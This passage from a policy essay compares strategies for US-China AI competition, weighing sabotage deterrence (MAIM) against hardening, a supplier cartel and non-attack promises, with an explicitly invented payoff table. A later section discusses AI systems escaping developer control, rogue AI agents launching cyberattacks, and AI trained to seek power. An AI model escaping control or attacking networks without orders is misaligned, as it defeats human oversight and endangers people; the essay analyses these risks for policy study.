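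Under his strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and Washington would adopt the promise as doctrine. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries did not expect to be subjugated. Both governments would cooperate against shared dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

The second element is better intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere, which Mazarr expects to become more important than information about foreign armies. It would include signs of misuse or loss of control, evidence of who was behind an attack, and which AI capabilities were advancing fastest. Gathering it could make the promise not to attack harder to believe. To follow Chinese progress closely, American agencies would have to break into Chinese networks, and the access that lets them read a laboratory's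 files might also let them damage its models. If Beijing found the intruders, it would have only Washington's assurance that they were there to gather information.

The third element is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, including in the wider economy's ability to use AI. Whether this would keep the race going depends on how far behind a government is willing to fall. Suppose each side's estimate of the other's progress could be off by up to four months. If neither could tolerate any lag, each would try to stay four months ahead by its own estimate, and both would keep accelerating. If both could tolerate a one-year lag, neither would need to speed up until it appeared to be eight months behind. Mazarr's belief in gradual progress implies a large tolerance, whereas MAIM's proponents think a lag of a few months could be fatal.

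The last and most important element is resilience. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend AI facilities and add spare capacity so that nobody could expect to cripple the industry with one attack. He would also strengthen cybersecurity across the country, train the public, prepare services to run during disruption, and support research on keeping AI systems under control. He also wants attackers to expect retaliation by a wide range of means, because he thinks secure retaliation kept the peace under MAD.

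### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, want to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. A small "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for military systems, such as verifiable digital watermarks, separate hardware, and reasoning that people can audit. Members would share military AI only with countries that met the standards. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate limits on nuclear exports and kept India out of much of the trade until 2008.

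Companies might join because governments are large customers, or because they fear being shut out. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also help with enforcement that a company cannot do alone.

The cartel could reduce ordinary suspicion about which drones and data centers serve the military. But a company could start an intelligence recursion on its civilian computers without breaking any rule about marking weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the arrangement works only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. MAIM's proponents fear exactly such an advantage, so the cartel offers little to a government that agrees with them.

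### Whether hardening removes the reason to strike

Mazarr, Mueller and Frelinger all want to make AI facilities harder to disrupt. They reason that a government has little to gain from attacking a program it cannot stop, and that a country confident of surviving an attack has less need to act first. But Hendrycks and colleagues want facilities to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival rejects talks and inspections and hardens its projects, other states will have ample proof of its hostile intentions. They expect an "opaque, heavily hardened race" to bring panic and uncontrolled escalation.

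*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes how this could happen. An AI company could use large numbers of AI systems to fix its software, while its government guarded the buildings and used better surveillance to catch saboteurs. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A government might then fire on a data center after wrongly concluding that a rival was training its most advanced AI there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work.

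Hardening would not have to succeed everywhere to cause this, because a single state that could no longer break in, or could break in but not do enough damage, might see missiles as its only option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with capable hackers, so some states may already be close to this position.

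The effect of hardening an AI project depends on how much a rival government fears it. Suppose the rival can wait, hack the project or fire missiles at it. Hacking stops an unprotected project 60 percent of the time with a 5 percent risk of war, and missiles stop it 80 percent of the time with a 40 percent risk of war. If the project's owner secures its software, hacking works only 10 percent of the time. If the owner also spreads its computing power over many sites, missiles work only 30 percent of the time. The table adds the risk of war to the remaining risk of disaster from the AI, in percent, and treats the two as equally bad. All the figures are invented.

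| Risk from the rival's AI | The rival's defenses | Wait | Hack | Fire missiles | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 30 | 17 | 46 | Hack |
| 30 | Secure software | 30 | 32 | 46 | Wait |
| 60 | None | 60 | 29 | 52 | Hack |
| 60 | Secure software | 60 | 59 | 52 | Fire missiles |
| 60 | Secure software, many sites | 60 | 59 | 82 | Hack, barely |

Without defenses, the government hacks the project whenever it puts the risk above about 8 percent. Once the software is secure, the government waits until it puts the risk at 50 percent and then fires missiles. Better security therefore prevents an attack when the government's estimate is between those two levels, which supports the critics. At 50 percent or above, the government fires missiles instead of hacking, which supports the proponents. MAIM in effect allows more frequent small attacks in order to avoid a rare large one.

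In the last row, where the rival is protected against both kinds of attack, the government would gain almost nothing from either. The dangerous period comes earlier, when the software is secure but the computing power is still concentrated in a few places. Companies are likely to pass through this period, because fixing software is cheaper than building new sites and also keeps out thieves. A government following the critics' advice would have to spread out computing power at least as fast as it improved cybersecurity, even though a growing share of computing power is going to the largest sites.

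Hiding a project could also raise a rival's estimate of the danger from 30 to 60. If the software is secure, that is enough to change the rival's best choice from waiting to firing missiles. Spare chips, extra power equipment and copies of models at other sites make an attack less useful without hiding what the company is doing. Mazarr lists both concealment and redundancy, but redundancy is much safer. However, a company can use spare chips to speed up its research, so inspectors might have to confirm that the reserve was idle. The critics' strategies would then need some of the same transparency that MAIM's proponents want.

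### Who would stop an AI that nobody controls

MAIM's proponents also want to prevent an AI from escaping its developers' control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this risk to grow during an intelligence recursion, because people would supervise the work much less. They add that even the developer's allies would then have reason to object. Under MAIM, foreign governments may sabotage a reckless laboratory even if its own government does nothing.

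The alternatives give up that check. Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI systems taking over weapons and starting wars themselves, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Rideout does not try to slow anyone's AI research, so it would not restrain a careless project abroad. Resilient Equilibrium does more. Mazarr wants governments to look for signs of lost control and to invest in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But he expects such failures to be serious and separate, which resilience can handle. Resilience would help much less against a system that could defeat every defense at once.

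Other RAND work treats loss of control as something governments can prepare for. In the Robot Insurgency exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players advised the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible proved central to the international response. Mueller and Mazarr both recommend better attribution, which would also help keep a government from blaming a rival for an attack nobody had ordered. In July 2026, RAND published a related argument that a country able to manage damaging AI incidents could gain an advantage over its competitors.

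The critics could also argue that peace has to come first. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, identify two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control of their own affairs, and competing states must remain stable enough to make this possible. Threats of sabotage could weaken the cooperation that safety depends on if they made the great powers less stable.

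Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a delay would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe. But they think states under MAIM might also build AI systems to police and outmaneuver their rivals, which could reward the systems for seeking power. They judge MAIM's overall effect on safety unclear, partly because states would train AI to favor themselves even without it.

A promise not to attack could include an exception for an AI that had escaped control. But an American official who wanted to stop a Chinese project for other reasons could claim that its AI was escaping, and Beijing would know this. The exception would be safer if it required both governments to agree that control had been lost, though the state whose AI had escaped might be the last to admit it.

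### Whether a promise not to attack would be believed

Mazarr admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a foundation for further measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt a different promise, that a state would use superintelligence only peacefully. Mazarr's promise would not remove that doubt even if both sides fully believed it. Americans who trusted China not to sabotage a data center might still fear what China would do with a superintelligence, which would give their government a reason to break its own promise.

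India and Pakistan made a narrower promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January. Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site, although they have fought since the agreement. But everyone would notice an attack on a reactor, and the fallout might reach the attacker. Covert damage to a training run would be hard to detect and would not harm the attacker, so a promise not to do it would be easier to break.

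In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were publicly saying that China had broken the agreement. Judging by that experience, a similar promise not to sabotage AI might reduce attacks for a year or two, and would be weakest when one side thought the other was about to win.

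Mazarr's other measures could make a promise easier to keep. A government that is confident of its position and can recover from an attack loses less if the promise is false, so it can risk believing the promise. In this respect his strategy is more coherent than a promise alone, but it is still a poor guide for a government that has fallen far behind.

Mueller recommends talks between the United States and China on AI risks and shared benefits. He expects them to help "in at least a small way", and thinks planners should not assume that today's hostility will last as long as the race does. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange is due by November, so it is too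 early to say whether the talks will lead to anything more.

An incident channel would be most useful if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders, because the government responsible could quickly explain what had happened. The channel would not commit either side to leave the other's AI projects alone, and it would help only if officials used it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined.
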